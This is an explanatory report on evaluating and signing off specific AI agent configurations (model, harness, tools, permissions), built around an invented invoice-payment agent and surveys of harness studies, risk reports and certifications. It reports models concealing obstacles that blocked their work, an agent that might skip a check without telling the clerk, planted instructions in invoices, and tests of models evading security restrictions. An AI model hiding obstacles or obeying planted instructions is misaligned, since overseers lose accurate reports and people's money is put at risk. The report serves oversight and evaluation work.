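# Readiness evaluation and sign-off for specific configurations of AI agents

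## What a readiness sign-off says about an AI agent

A readiness sign-off is a dated decision by a named person that an AI agent, set up in one exact way, may do a stated job under stated conditions. Before the sign-off, people record the agent's setup, test it, and judge whether the results are good enough for the job. Organisations need this decision because agents act on live systems. An agent with access to a bank account can pay the wrong amount if it gets a sum wrong, whereas a chatbot that makes the same mistake only produces incorrect text, which a reader may catch.

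An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. There is no generally agreed definition, as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges, but most definitions share these features. An agent works in a loop. Software around the model sends it a task, instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the model's next input, and calls the model again, until the task is finished or the software stops the run. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) does not count a model alone as an agent, because a language model does not keep such a loop going by itself.

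In an invented example, a company uses an agent to match supplier invoices to purchase orders and pay them. The agent makes payments of up to 1,000 euros on its own and passes larger ones to a clerk. The payment server enforces this limit. The agent runs on one dated version of a model, with the seventh version of its system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every task). Its four tools are order lookup, supplier lookup, payment and email. It handles 2,000 invoices a week, so a fault that affects one invoice in a thousand would occur about twice a week.

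### The parts of a configuration

A configuration is everything that together makes up one agent as deployed. Each part shapes behaviour in its own way.

| Part | What it contributes | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the text before it and picks the next action | One dated version |
| Prompts | Give the role, the procedure and the priorities in ordinary language | The seventh version of the system prompt |
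| Harness | Builds the model's input, runs its tool calls, retries failures and decides when to stop | The software that takes each invoice through the loop |
| Tools | Fix which actions are possible at all | Order lookup, supplier lookup, payment, email |
| Permissions | Fix which actions the agent may take alone, with approval or never | Payments up to 1,000 euros alone, larger ones through the clerk |
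| Data sources | Supply the facts on which the model relies | Purchase-order and supplier records |
| Memory | Carries information from one step or session to the next | Results of lookups already made for an invoice |
| Safeguards | Stop or catch an action after the model has chosen it | The server's payment limit and the clerk's approval |
| Environment | Holds the systems, accounts and network where actions take effect | The live payment, records and email systems |

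Gertler and his co-authors use a different list, which divides the harness alone into eight components. They separate two components only if each can fail without the other. For example, they separate sandboxing, which limits the files and networks an agent can reach, from permissions, which set what it is authorized to do. An agent can stay inside its sandbox and still delete something it had no authority to delete, and a strict approval rule can't contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

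The same test shows why it matters where the 1,000-euro limit is set. If it were only in the system prompt, the model could misread it or follow a contrary instruction planted in an invoice. The payment server refuses any transfer above the limit, whatever the model has concluded. IMDA therefore prefers limits that work by fixed rules outside the model, and *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems and authorising their use, requires them for every action an agent can cause. But the limit cannot detect a false invoice, and it caps each payment but not the total, so two thousand wrong payments at the limit in one week would come to two million euros.

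Together, the parts determine what IMDA calls the agent's action-space and autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, and it depends on tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach the goal, and it depends on the instructions and on how closely people are involved. IMDA's scale runs from a person approving every action to people only reviewing the record afterwards. The invoice agent falls in between because a person approves only the critical steps. A company could widen the agent's action-space without changing its autonomy, for example by adding a tool that edits supplier bank details. It could also increase the agent's autonomy without changing its action-space, by removing the clerk. Either change would produce a different agent to evaluate, even with the same model.

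### Capability and readiness

Readiness is whether the evidence supports using a specific configuration of an agent for a stated job under stated conditions. It differs from capability, which is what the agent can do in a test. A very capable agent can be far from ready, for instance when nobody has tested it with the permissions it will have. A weaker agent may be ready for a narrow job that it does the same way every time.

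*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its output before it takes effect, but may be unacceptable when it runs unattended. The paper therefore measures four properties besides accuracy: consistency across repeated runs, robustness when wording or data formats change or a tool breaks, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence tracks its success), and safety, defined narrowly as how often the agent breaks its constraints and how much harm follows.

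Two agents with the same success rate can score very differently on their measure of consistency. They run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, and score the task (2*p* − 1)². A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. One fails on the same fifth of its tasks in every run and scores 1. The other fails one run in five on every task and scores 0.36. If the invoice agent were of the first kind, the company could learn which invoices it gets wrong and send those to the clerk. An agent of the second kind could fail on any invoice, so the company would have no such group to send.

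Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that accuracy had risen but overall reliability had improved only a little. Stated confidence became more accurate and violations became rarer, but consistency hardly changed. They used two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and cut one benchmark to 26 customer-service tasks because others had found errors in the rest. The gap between the gains in accuracy and reliability may well be different for invoices or for newer models.

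*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) approaches the distinction by measuring how much human review agents need. The agents answered audit questions from patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence, and a rule sent low-confidence verdicts to a clinician. Two of the 16 agents were almost equally accurate when working alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a combined accuracy of 76% with the clinician, the first needed review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. At 2,000 cases a week, that would mean 784 reviews against 592, so the slightly less accurate agent would cost less to run. Such differences can arise when one agent's confidence predicts its errors better than another's. The percentages depend on an assumption about how often the reviewer gets a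 case right, so they are more reliable for comparing agents than for planning staffing.

Better models may close part of the gap between capability and readiness, but some of what a deployment needs is not a property of the model. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) observes that the same model can power an assistant that only reads records or an agent that changes them, and that testing the model cannot justify either use. It asks for three things: evidence that the organisation's systems can support and constrain the agent; permission under law, contract and internal policy; and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. The invoice agent, for example, would need authority to move the company's money even if it had a perfect test score. The framework is a proposal, worked through on a fictional bank, and nobody has shown that it leads to better decisions, but the three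 requirements seem sound.

### The form of a sign-off

A complete sign-off says that configuration X may do job Y in environment Z, under oversight W, based on evidence E, until date D or change C. For the invoice agent, X is the dated model, the seventh prompt, the harness, the four tools and the rest of the table above. Y is matching supplier invoices to purchase orders and paying those up to 1,000 euros. Z is the company's live payment, records and email systems. W is the clerk's decision on every larger payment. E is an identified set of test records, D is a calendar date, and C is a list of changes that end the permission early, with a new model version near the top.

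The practice is older than AI agents. *Authorization*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a senior official's decision to authorise a system to operate and explicitly accept the risk of running it. A form that the US tax agency, the IRS, uses for its information systems has a termination date three years out, terms and conditions, and spaces for the authorising official and the system owner to sign. Srivastava applies the same idea to AI systems and adds the rule that "an expired authorization is no authorization."

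Each element limits what the sign-off covers. Without X, it covers whatever is running under the agent's name, which may not be what was tested. Gertler and colleagues cite a case in which one model scored 2% on a set of coding tasks in one harness and 12% in another. Without Y, people tend to use the agent for other kinds of work. Someone forwards a credit note or an expense claim, the agent processes it, and the company is now relying on the agent for work that nobody examined. Without Z, people take good results from a test system with tidy supplier records as results about the live system, which has duplicates and half-finished entries.

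Oversight is the element most easily mistaken for a minor detail. The figures from the clinical audits describe an agent and a reviewer working together, so they no longer apply if the reviewer is removed. The same is true of the invoice agent if the clerk is on leave for August and a colleague approves everything in the queue.

Without E, a sign-off records only the signer's confidence. No one can check it or tell which tests to repeat after a change. For this reason, Srivastava keeps separate records of the test result, the assessment of what that result supports, and the decision. Passing a test does not by itself authorise anything. He concedes that a record can satisfy all his rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

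A sign-off needs both a calendar date and a list of changes. A date alone does not help if the supplier replaces the model the morning after the signature, and a list of changes misses slow drift, such as a gradual shift in the kinds of invoice that arrive. Choosing the date is largely a matter of judgement. The IRS form uses three years, while Srivastava suggests a maximum of 90 days for the risks that most need watching and a year for the mildest, as illustrative defaults rather than findings. The invoice agent would handle about 26,000 invoices in 90 days.

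Approval of a model, a product or a supplier lacks most of these elements. It may show that a developer tests its models with care or that a vendor protects its customers' data, and an evaluator can use that as part of E. But the people who grant the approval have normally not seen the seventh version of the company's prompt, the supplier records or the clerk. In US government practice, NIST's *authorization to use* lets an official rely on a package of documents that another organisation has produced, but the official must still explicitly accept the risk to their own agency.

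### The people involved

A sign-off usually involves four roles, though their names vary between organisations. The builder chooses the model, writes the prompts, connects the tools and sets the permissions. The evaluator designs and runs the tests and reports what conclusions the results support. The business owner wants the work done and is accountable for the use of the agent; for the invoice agent, this would be the head of accounts payable. The approver, perhaps the finance director, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and signs. The clerk has none of these roles, but the clerk's work is part of the configuration being judged, so the evaluator has to examine it too.

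Organisations divide the work in different ways. IMDA describes how PwC Singapore does it for an application in which three agents draft sections of internal reports. A use case owner is accountable for the application's use and confirms that it serves a legitimate need, a technology risk team advises on controls, a development unit builds and monitors the application, and the staff who use it check each draft. None of these four is a separate tester. That may be enough for drafts that a specialist reads before anyone relies on them, but an invoice for 900 euros gets no such review.

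Srivastava grades evidence by how independent its producer is from the team that builds or operates the agent. The producer can be that team itself, a separate team under the same management, an independent function with its own reporting line, or an outside party with no commercial stake in the result. Where the possible harm is severe or irreversible, he does not accept evidence from the building or operating team alone, and he requires an approver who is neither the evaluator nor the business owner. He judges the harm as it would be without safeguards, so a payment limit does not lower its grade. In his synthetic example of an agent that issues refunds, a wrongful refund counts as moderate and partly reversible, while showing one customer's data to another counts as irreversible. By the same reasoning, the invoice agent's email tool could trigger the strict rule more readily than its payments,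 because the company can sometimes recover money but cannot recall a supplier's bank details after the agent sends them to a stranger.

Srivastava hypothesizes that independent evaluators find failures that builders miss, but says this still needs a study. For now, the argument for separating the roles rests on ordinary conflicts of interest. The builder has a design to defend, and the business owner wants the agent in use because 2,000 invoices are arriving next week.

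## How much behaviour changes when the configuration changes

In 2026, several groups held an agent's model fixed, changed the other parts of the configuration and compared the results, mostly on coding, office and medical tasks. Their results support approving a specific configuration, rather than approving the model once and letting everything around it change freely. However, the effects ranged from negligible to very large, and most of the studies measured task success rather than harm.

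An agent's score also changes between runs of the same configuration. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of three models and two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software faults for agents to repair. Scores based on one run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. A gap of two or three points between two harnesses may therefore be due to chance.

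### One model in several harnesses

*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested eight models in each of four harnesses on 67 office tasks in ten languages. The agent received documents and spreadsheets and had to produce finished files, which scripts checked against a weighted list of requirements. A score of 1 means every file met every requirement. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code, the harness made by its developer, Anthropic, and 0.698 in OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.1 scored between 0.781 and 0.790 across the four harnesses.

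These figures are the best of three full runs, so they overstate every agent's typical performance. The study also scores each task by its best run, and on that measure Opus 4.8 reached 0.927 in Claude Code and 0.786 in Codex. The gap shrinks from 0.225 to 0.141, which suggests that Opus 4.8 scored lower in Codex partly because it completed some tasks in only some runs. GLM-5.2 was less consistent across harnesses than GLM-5.1. Its scores ranged from 0.823 to 0.887, and its best harness was Codex, where Opus 4.8 did worst.

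In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in 66 configurations. They combined five models with four harnesses, added two pairings of a model with its developer's own harness, and ran each combination on three benchmarks, keeping the harnesses close to their default settings. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, which of two leading models ranked higher depended on the harness.

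| Harness | Tasks solved by Claude Opus 5 | Tasks solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |

Each number comes from one scored run per task. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, but its fall from 36 to 19 is unlikely to be. Cost also changed with the harness. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved fewer tasks.

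In the logs, the model nearly always started the repair itself when something went wrong, so the result often depended on whether the harness returned the error in a usable form. This may explain why the same model does well in one harness and badly in another. PI's command line has no default time limit, and 34 runs got stuck on a command that never finished, with no error for the model to act on. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical failures. In one task, Kimi K3 had worked out a repair to a payments system but sent the same badly formed edit four times, and OpenHands ended the run before the model had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen.

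Models do not always perform best in their developer's own harness. GPT-6 Astra did not get its best score in Codex on any of the three benchmarks, and Claude Opus 5 did better in OpenHands than in Claude Code on Terminal-Bench 4. For four of the five models, the best harness also changed from one benchmark to another. Only Kimi K3 did best in the same harness, openJiuwen, on all three, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. A coding leaderboard therefore gives a company little assurance that the harness it picks will work well on invoices.

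Public leaderboards contain many more pairings, but under less controlled conditions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found 20 models with results in at least three harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 points, and 14 of the 20 models had a gap of at least 10 points. The submitting teams may have used different prompts, software versions and budgets, so the gaps cannot be attributed to the harness alone.

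On SWE-bench Verified the gaps can be much smaller. Guo and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a harness of roughly 100 lines of code, and 77.6% in the much more elaborate OpenHands. The difference is four tasks in 500, well within the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs. The older GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% across three harnesses on the same benchmark. Stronger models may depend less on the harness on some tasks, but the results for Claude Opus 5 show that this does not always hold.

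### Splitting the variation in scores

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. They treat each score as a sum of five terms:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run deviation

The model effect is how far a model's average across all harnesses lies from the overall average. The harness effect is the same difference for a harness's average across all models. The interaction is how far a model-harness pair's average lies from the sum of the overall average and those two effects, and the last term is how far a single run lies from its pair's average.

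The results for OpenHands and PI in the table above are an example. The four numbers average 31. Claude averages 27.5, so its model effect is −3.5. The average in OpenHands is 33.5, so its harness effect is +2.5. These effects predict that Claude in OpenHands would solve 31 − 3.5 + 2.5 = 30 tasks. It solved 36, so the interaction is +6. The interaction is also +6 for GPT-6 Astra in PI, and −6 for the other two pairs.

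Each effect's share is calculated by squaring the effect and adding up the squares over the four results. This gives 49 for the model, 25 for the harness and 144 for the interaction, or 22%, 11% and 66% of the total. The example exaggerates the interaction, because these two harnesses show the sharpest reversal in the study and because, with one run per task, some of the measured interaction is chance.

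The interaction matters most for approval. When it is large, an evaluator can't measure a harness's effect once and add it to any model's score, so the company can't approve models and harnesses separately. A company that moved from OpenHands to PI because GPT-6 Astra did better there would have seen Claude Opus 5 lose almost half its successes.

Wang and colleagues measured the shares on a larger scale, running five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each (8,025 runs). The tasks involved calculating risk scores, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data, and working through hospital and insurance websites. They ran the models on their own servers and kept the time limits the same. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and run-to-run differences for 18%. For finding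 facts in long histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%.

The model therefore mattered most, which is evidence against the stronger claims about harnesses. The study could distinguish the best harness from the second best with 95% confidence in only 2 of 20 combinations of a model and a kind of task, both with GPT-OSS-120B. But other pairs of harnesses can differ more. On the website tasks, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.26 in Claude Code and zero in both Codex and Hermes.

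By contrast, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination of model and harness twice. The simplest harness had no retries or checks, and the fullest added self-checking, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state. Moving from the simplest to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model within one harness shifted them by 2.5 to 5.0 points. Applying the same squaring to their nine average scores gives about 88% for the harness, 9% for the interaction and 3% for the model.

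The two studies disagree largely because of what they compared. Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a leaderboard and built deliberately different harnesses, so the harness was likely to account for a large share of the differences in scores. Wang and colleagues used existing harnesses and models of more varied ability. Even within their study, the relative effects of model and harness depended on which models were included. With all five models, changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness on every kind of task, but with only the three main models this was no longer true for finding facts in long histories.

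The ranking reversals in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues are also less reliable than they look. They count six reversals in nine comparisons, but three depend on a lead of half a point, which is one solved task in 200 runs. An evaluator can't apply the harness share from either study to the invoice agent, so the agent's own model and harness need testing together.

### Reported gaps that mix several changes

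Zhang and colleagues also collected harness effects that others had published. Their table includes the following cases, each with the model held fixed.

| Test | Change around the model | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | A standard harness replaced by Claude Code | 45.9% to 55.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Grok 4 | SWE-agent replaced by the developer's own harness | 58.6% to 72–75% |
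| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | New prompt, added software layers and checks | 52.8% to 66.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.4 | Automatic redesign of the harness | 69.7% to 77.0% |
| Tasks set by Vercel, a software company | 15 tools reduced to 2 | 80% to 100% |
| SWE-bench Pro, several models | One search assistant added | 2.1 to 2.2 points |

Most of these rows can't show which component made the difference, because replacing the harness changes the prompt, the tools and the retry rules at once. Some of the figures also come from companies describing their own products. Zhang and colleagues call the public evidence observational. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, which would make the rows based on that benchmark less reliable.

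Some announcements combine a new harness with a new model. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it reported that computer tasks finished 1.9 times faster than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also updated the Codex harness at the same time. A company that adopts only the new model may not get the full speedup.

### Context, tools and prompts

Wang and colleagues built a simple harness and switched off one mechanism at a time to find out which parts matter. They tested two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B, on all 107 tasks.

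One mechanism summarises older steps when the model's input becomes too long. The researchers tested its removal with an input limit low enough to make summaries necessary. Qwen's score on the website tasks fell from 0.44 to about 0.05, because the history overflowed the limit in 67 of 72 runs, and GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.18 to about 0.01. In the commercial and open-source harnesses with their normal limits, summarising occurred in only 2–5% of runs, so it could explain little of the difference between those harnesses.

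Another mechanism shows the model its current plan at every turn. Removing it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on the website tasks by 0.18 but did not change Qwen's. An evaluator who had tested only Qwen on those tasks might have approved the removal for both models.

The researchers also changed how the model reached its tools, but not what the tools did. Instead of listing all the tools, the harness made the model search for one and then call it through a second command. Both models tended to find a tool and then call it directly by name, which the harness rejected. On the calculation tasks, Qwen used three times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) but got the same score. On the patient histories, its score fell by 0.14.

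In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of presenting tools to an agent in a text simulation of household chores. The sparse version gave each tool a one-line description. The rich version gave longer descriptions, listed the valid tools at every step and noted what the agent was carrying. On the hardest chores, which involve moving two objects, GPT-5 Mini succeeded 17.1% of the time with the sparse version and 61.0% with the rich one. Because the rich version changed three things, the improvement can't be attributed to the longer descriptions alone.

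They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on one set of tools and tested it on another that had the same functions but different names, with 13 tools merged into 5. With the better of two training methods, success fell by 17.3 points for the agent trained and tested with the rich version and by 47.8 points for the one trained and tested with the sparse version. In the sparse case, 81.2% of the agent's calls were no longer valid. Renaming the tools without merging them did much less damage. Large general models may adapt better, but a company that uses a small model trained on its own tools has reason to treat even a tidier tool list as a new configuration.

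The most relevant result for prompts comes from Codex, where added instructions substantially reduced how often GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In two of OpenAI's tests, both models left out such obstacles more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behaviour as "blocker deception".

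This is a developer's account of its own product, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, but it shows that a safety-relevant property can depend on text outside the model. If the invoice agent ran on GPT-6.2 Astra in another harness, it would not have those instructions unless the builder wrote similar ones. Without them, it might be more likely to finish an invoice when the supplier lookup was down and not tell the clerk that it had skipped the check.

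Prompts can also go out of date when the model changes. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggests revisiting instructions such as "be concise", because the new model already writes more briefly. This is advice rather than a measured effect, but an instruction that once shortened the invoice agent's emails could, with a new model, make it omit why it rejected an invoice.

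### Computing limits and access

The computer an agent runs on can affect its score even if the model, the prompt and the harness stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. At the strictest level, each task got exactly the memory and processing power the benchmark recommends, and the system stopped any task that exceeded them even briefly. The most generous level had no cap.

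Success was 6 percentage points higher with no resource cap than with the strictest one. Raising the cap to three times the recommended resources reduced crashes but did not clearly change the success rate, since most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. Most of the gain came above that level, where agents could use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. A model that tends to start by installing such packages gains more from the extra memory than one that writes a compact solution, so the cap can favour one model over another.

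The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The invoice agent mostly sends short requests to other systems, so memory probably affects it even less. Time limits could matter more if the live records system is slower than the test copy, though Anthropic did not measure this.

Access to information can have a larger effect. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor hid the record of past code changes and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor made both changes together, so the figures do not show which mattered more. An invoice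 agent could get a higher test score in the same way if its test system contained the payment records for the invoices it was supposed to judge.

### Which components matter

The evidence for the different parts of a configuration is uneven.

| Component | Evidence with the model held fixed |
|---|---|
| Harness as a whole | Strong: several controlled studies found effects, but their size depends on the model and the task |
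| Handling of long histories | Good but narrow: one controlled study with two models |
| How tools are named and presented | Good for small and mid-sized models; less clear for the largest |
| System prompt | Limited: a developer's own result on unreported obstacles |
| Computing limits | Good for coding tasks, where moderate changes had no clear effect |
| Network access and leftover data | Limited: one company's test, which changed both together |
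| Permissions, business data, memory between sessions, human approval | Presumed: none of these comparisons changed them separately |

For some of the presumed components, part of the effect is predictable without an experiment. Raising the payment limit from 1,000 to 5,000 euros lets the invoice agent make larger mistakes on its own, even if the model behaves the same. It is less certain whether the model would also behave differently, for example by checking less carefully when it knows that a clerk will look at the payment. Similarly, duplicate supplier records in the business data create chances to pay the wrong account, but the benchmark results do not show how often the agent would do so.

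The effect of the harness on harm is also largely assumed rather than measured. Wang and colleagues found that on calculations and patient histories, harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent gave any answer than in how good the answers were. If the same held for invoices, a poor harness would mainly leave more of them unfinished, causing delays but no financial loss. But a harness that repeats a payment request when the reply is lost could pay a supplier twice, and a benchmark that scores only finished files would not detect the second payment.

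## What general approvals cover and what they leave unproven

Before anyone tests the invoice agent, the company probably already has several approvals. The model's developer has published safety documents, the harness vendor may hold a product certificate, and the company may have a certified process for managing AI. How much work each one can save the evaluator depends on what its issuer examined, how long it is valid, and which changes invalidate it.

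### What developers publish about a model

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. It describes the model's abilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. The developer does most of this work itself. A card normally has no expiry date, but it describes only one version of the model, so it loses much of its value when the supplier moves customers to the next version.

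Outside groups sometimes do part of the evaluation. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, all supplied by Anthropic. METR also had ten business days of access to run a small number of its own tests. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text.

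A system card can help the evaluator of the invoice agent decide what to test. If it reports that a model sometimes hides obstacles, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.2 Astra, the evaluator can switch off the supplier lookup and see whether the agent tells the clerk. The card can't show how the agent will behave with the company's own prompt and harness.

Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they argue that their models as a group are unlikely to cause very serious harm. Anthropic issues one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a long section on misalignment, which is when models pursue aims their developers did not intend. It rests on a series of claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and ends with an overall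 assessment of the risk.

The August report describes Anthropic's models as of July 15, before the release of Claude Opus 5, so a company that runs its invoice agent on Opus 5 can't cite the report as an assessment of its model. An evaluator relying on the February edition would also have an outdated risk rating. In February, Anthropic put the chance that a model would tamper with the systems or decisions of an organisation using it at "very low". In August it raised this to "low" after security incidents involving its models, as SiliconANGLE reported.

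Even a current risk report is about harms far larger than a wrong payment. Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk would still be correct if the agent paid every duplicate invoice it received.

### When a reviewer accepts the conclusion but not the evidence

An outside reviewer can agree with a risk report's conclusion and still find its evidence inadequate. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August section for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would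 detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

How long a low-risk conclusion holds depends on the reason for it. If the risk is low because the model can't do much damage, that reason no longer applies once a more capable model replaces it, even if all the safeguards stay in place. The conclusion might still hold after the upgrade if the risk is low because the safeguards work. If a sign-off records only the word "low", its readers can't tell which changes should end it.

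The invoice agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose two reviewers find its remaining risk acceptable, one because it pays at most 1,000 euros per invoice and the other because it recognises false invoices. If the company raises the limit to 5,000 euros, the first reviewer's reason no longer holds.

METR had reached a similar split verdict in an earlier review of Anthropic's February report (METR, 2026). The report claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared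 since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but added that the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A reader who treated METR's agreement as approval of the whole section would miss this caveat.

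Customers usually can't settle such questions for themselves. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto their review, although it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. METR saw much more for its separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. The invoice company can read METR's conclusions but has to trust METR about much of the evidence behind them.

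### Separate reviews of the same model

OpenAI does not treat one review of a model as enough for every use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the life of a model into research, use by staff and release to customers. OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

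During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. When staff begin to use the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a large change in risk. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests replay records of earlier coding work to see how the new model behaves.

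Once a model is released, many more people use it, and some will try to misuse it. OpenAI therefore runs further safety evaluations, attacks its most advanced models with automated tools and publishes a system card. For the most capable models, it also brings in outside testers, and it reviews the warnings its monitoring raised while staff used the model, as 日本時事新聞 reports.

Both reviews can cover the same model, but they differ in what the model can reach, who uses it and which safeguards OpenAI relies on. All three change again when a customer connects the model to a payment server. OpenAI can't review that step because it doesn't know the customer's tools, records or staff, so the review is left to the customer.

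### Certificates for organisations and agents

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An outside certification body examines whether the organisation has policies, assigned responsibilities and risk assessments, and whether staff follow them. The certificate states the scope it covers and, as with other ISO management standards, normally runs for three years, with a smaller audit each year. A new prompt or model does not end the certification, because the auditor certified how the organisation handles such changes.

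PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* says the standard was never meant to establish whether one particular agent would leak customer data under pressure. If the invoice company holds the certificate, the evaluator can expect to find a procedure for assessing AI systems and a person responsible for it, but still needs evidence that someone followed the procedure for this agent and reached a sensible result. A certificate held by the model's developer is less direct evidence about the agent, since it describes how a different organisation is managed.

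AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents created by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), applies more directly to the agent itself. arc42's *AIUC-1* notes that the standard is the commercial initiative of a single small company. Certification covers a specific AI system or product scope and lasts 12 months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a vendor's guide. The holder needs technical testing at least every three months to keep the certification valid.

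The audit firm Sensiba starts by defining the product or agent and reviewing its architecture. According to Schellman, another audit firm, AIUC next helps the customer close any gaps and then runs the technical tests, after which a separate assessor audits the evidence. The tests cover invented answers, planted instructions, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. This process is more independent than a vendor testing itself, but AIUC tests the same agent it helps fix, and both AIUC and the auditors have a commercial interest in certification. These descriptions come from firms that sell audits or agents, so they show how the scheme should work but not how many faults it finds.

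If the company bought its invoice agent from a certified vendor, the auditors' test results on planted instructions and unsafe tool calls would be useful evidence. The evaluator should ask for the latest quarterly results and which model version, tools and data flows the auditors covered. The tests normally run on the vendor's product, so they may not cover a prompt or email tool the company has added since. The vendor could also change the model between quarterly tests.

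### Legal assessment and bank supervision

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

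For most of the listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and many regulated products, and issue certificates that last up to four or five years, depending on the kind of system. A substantial modification generally requires a new assessment.

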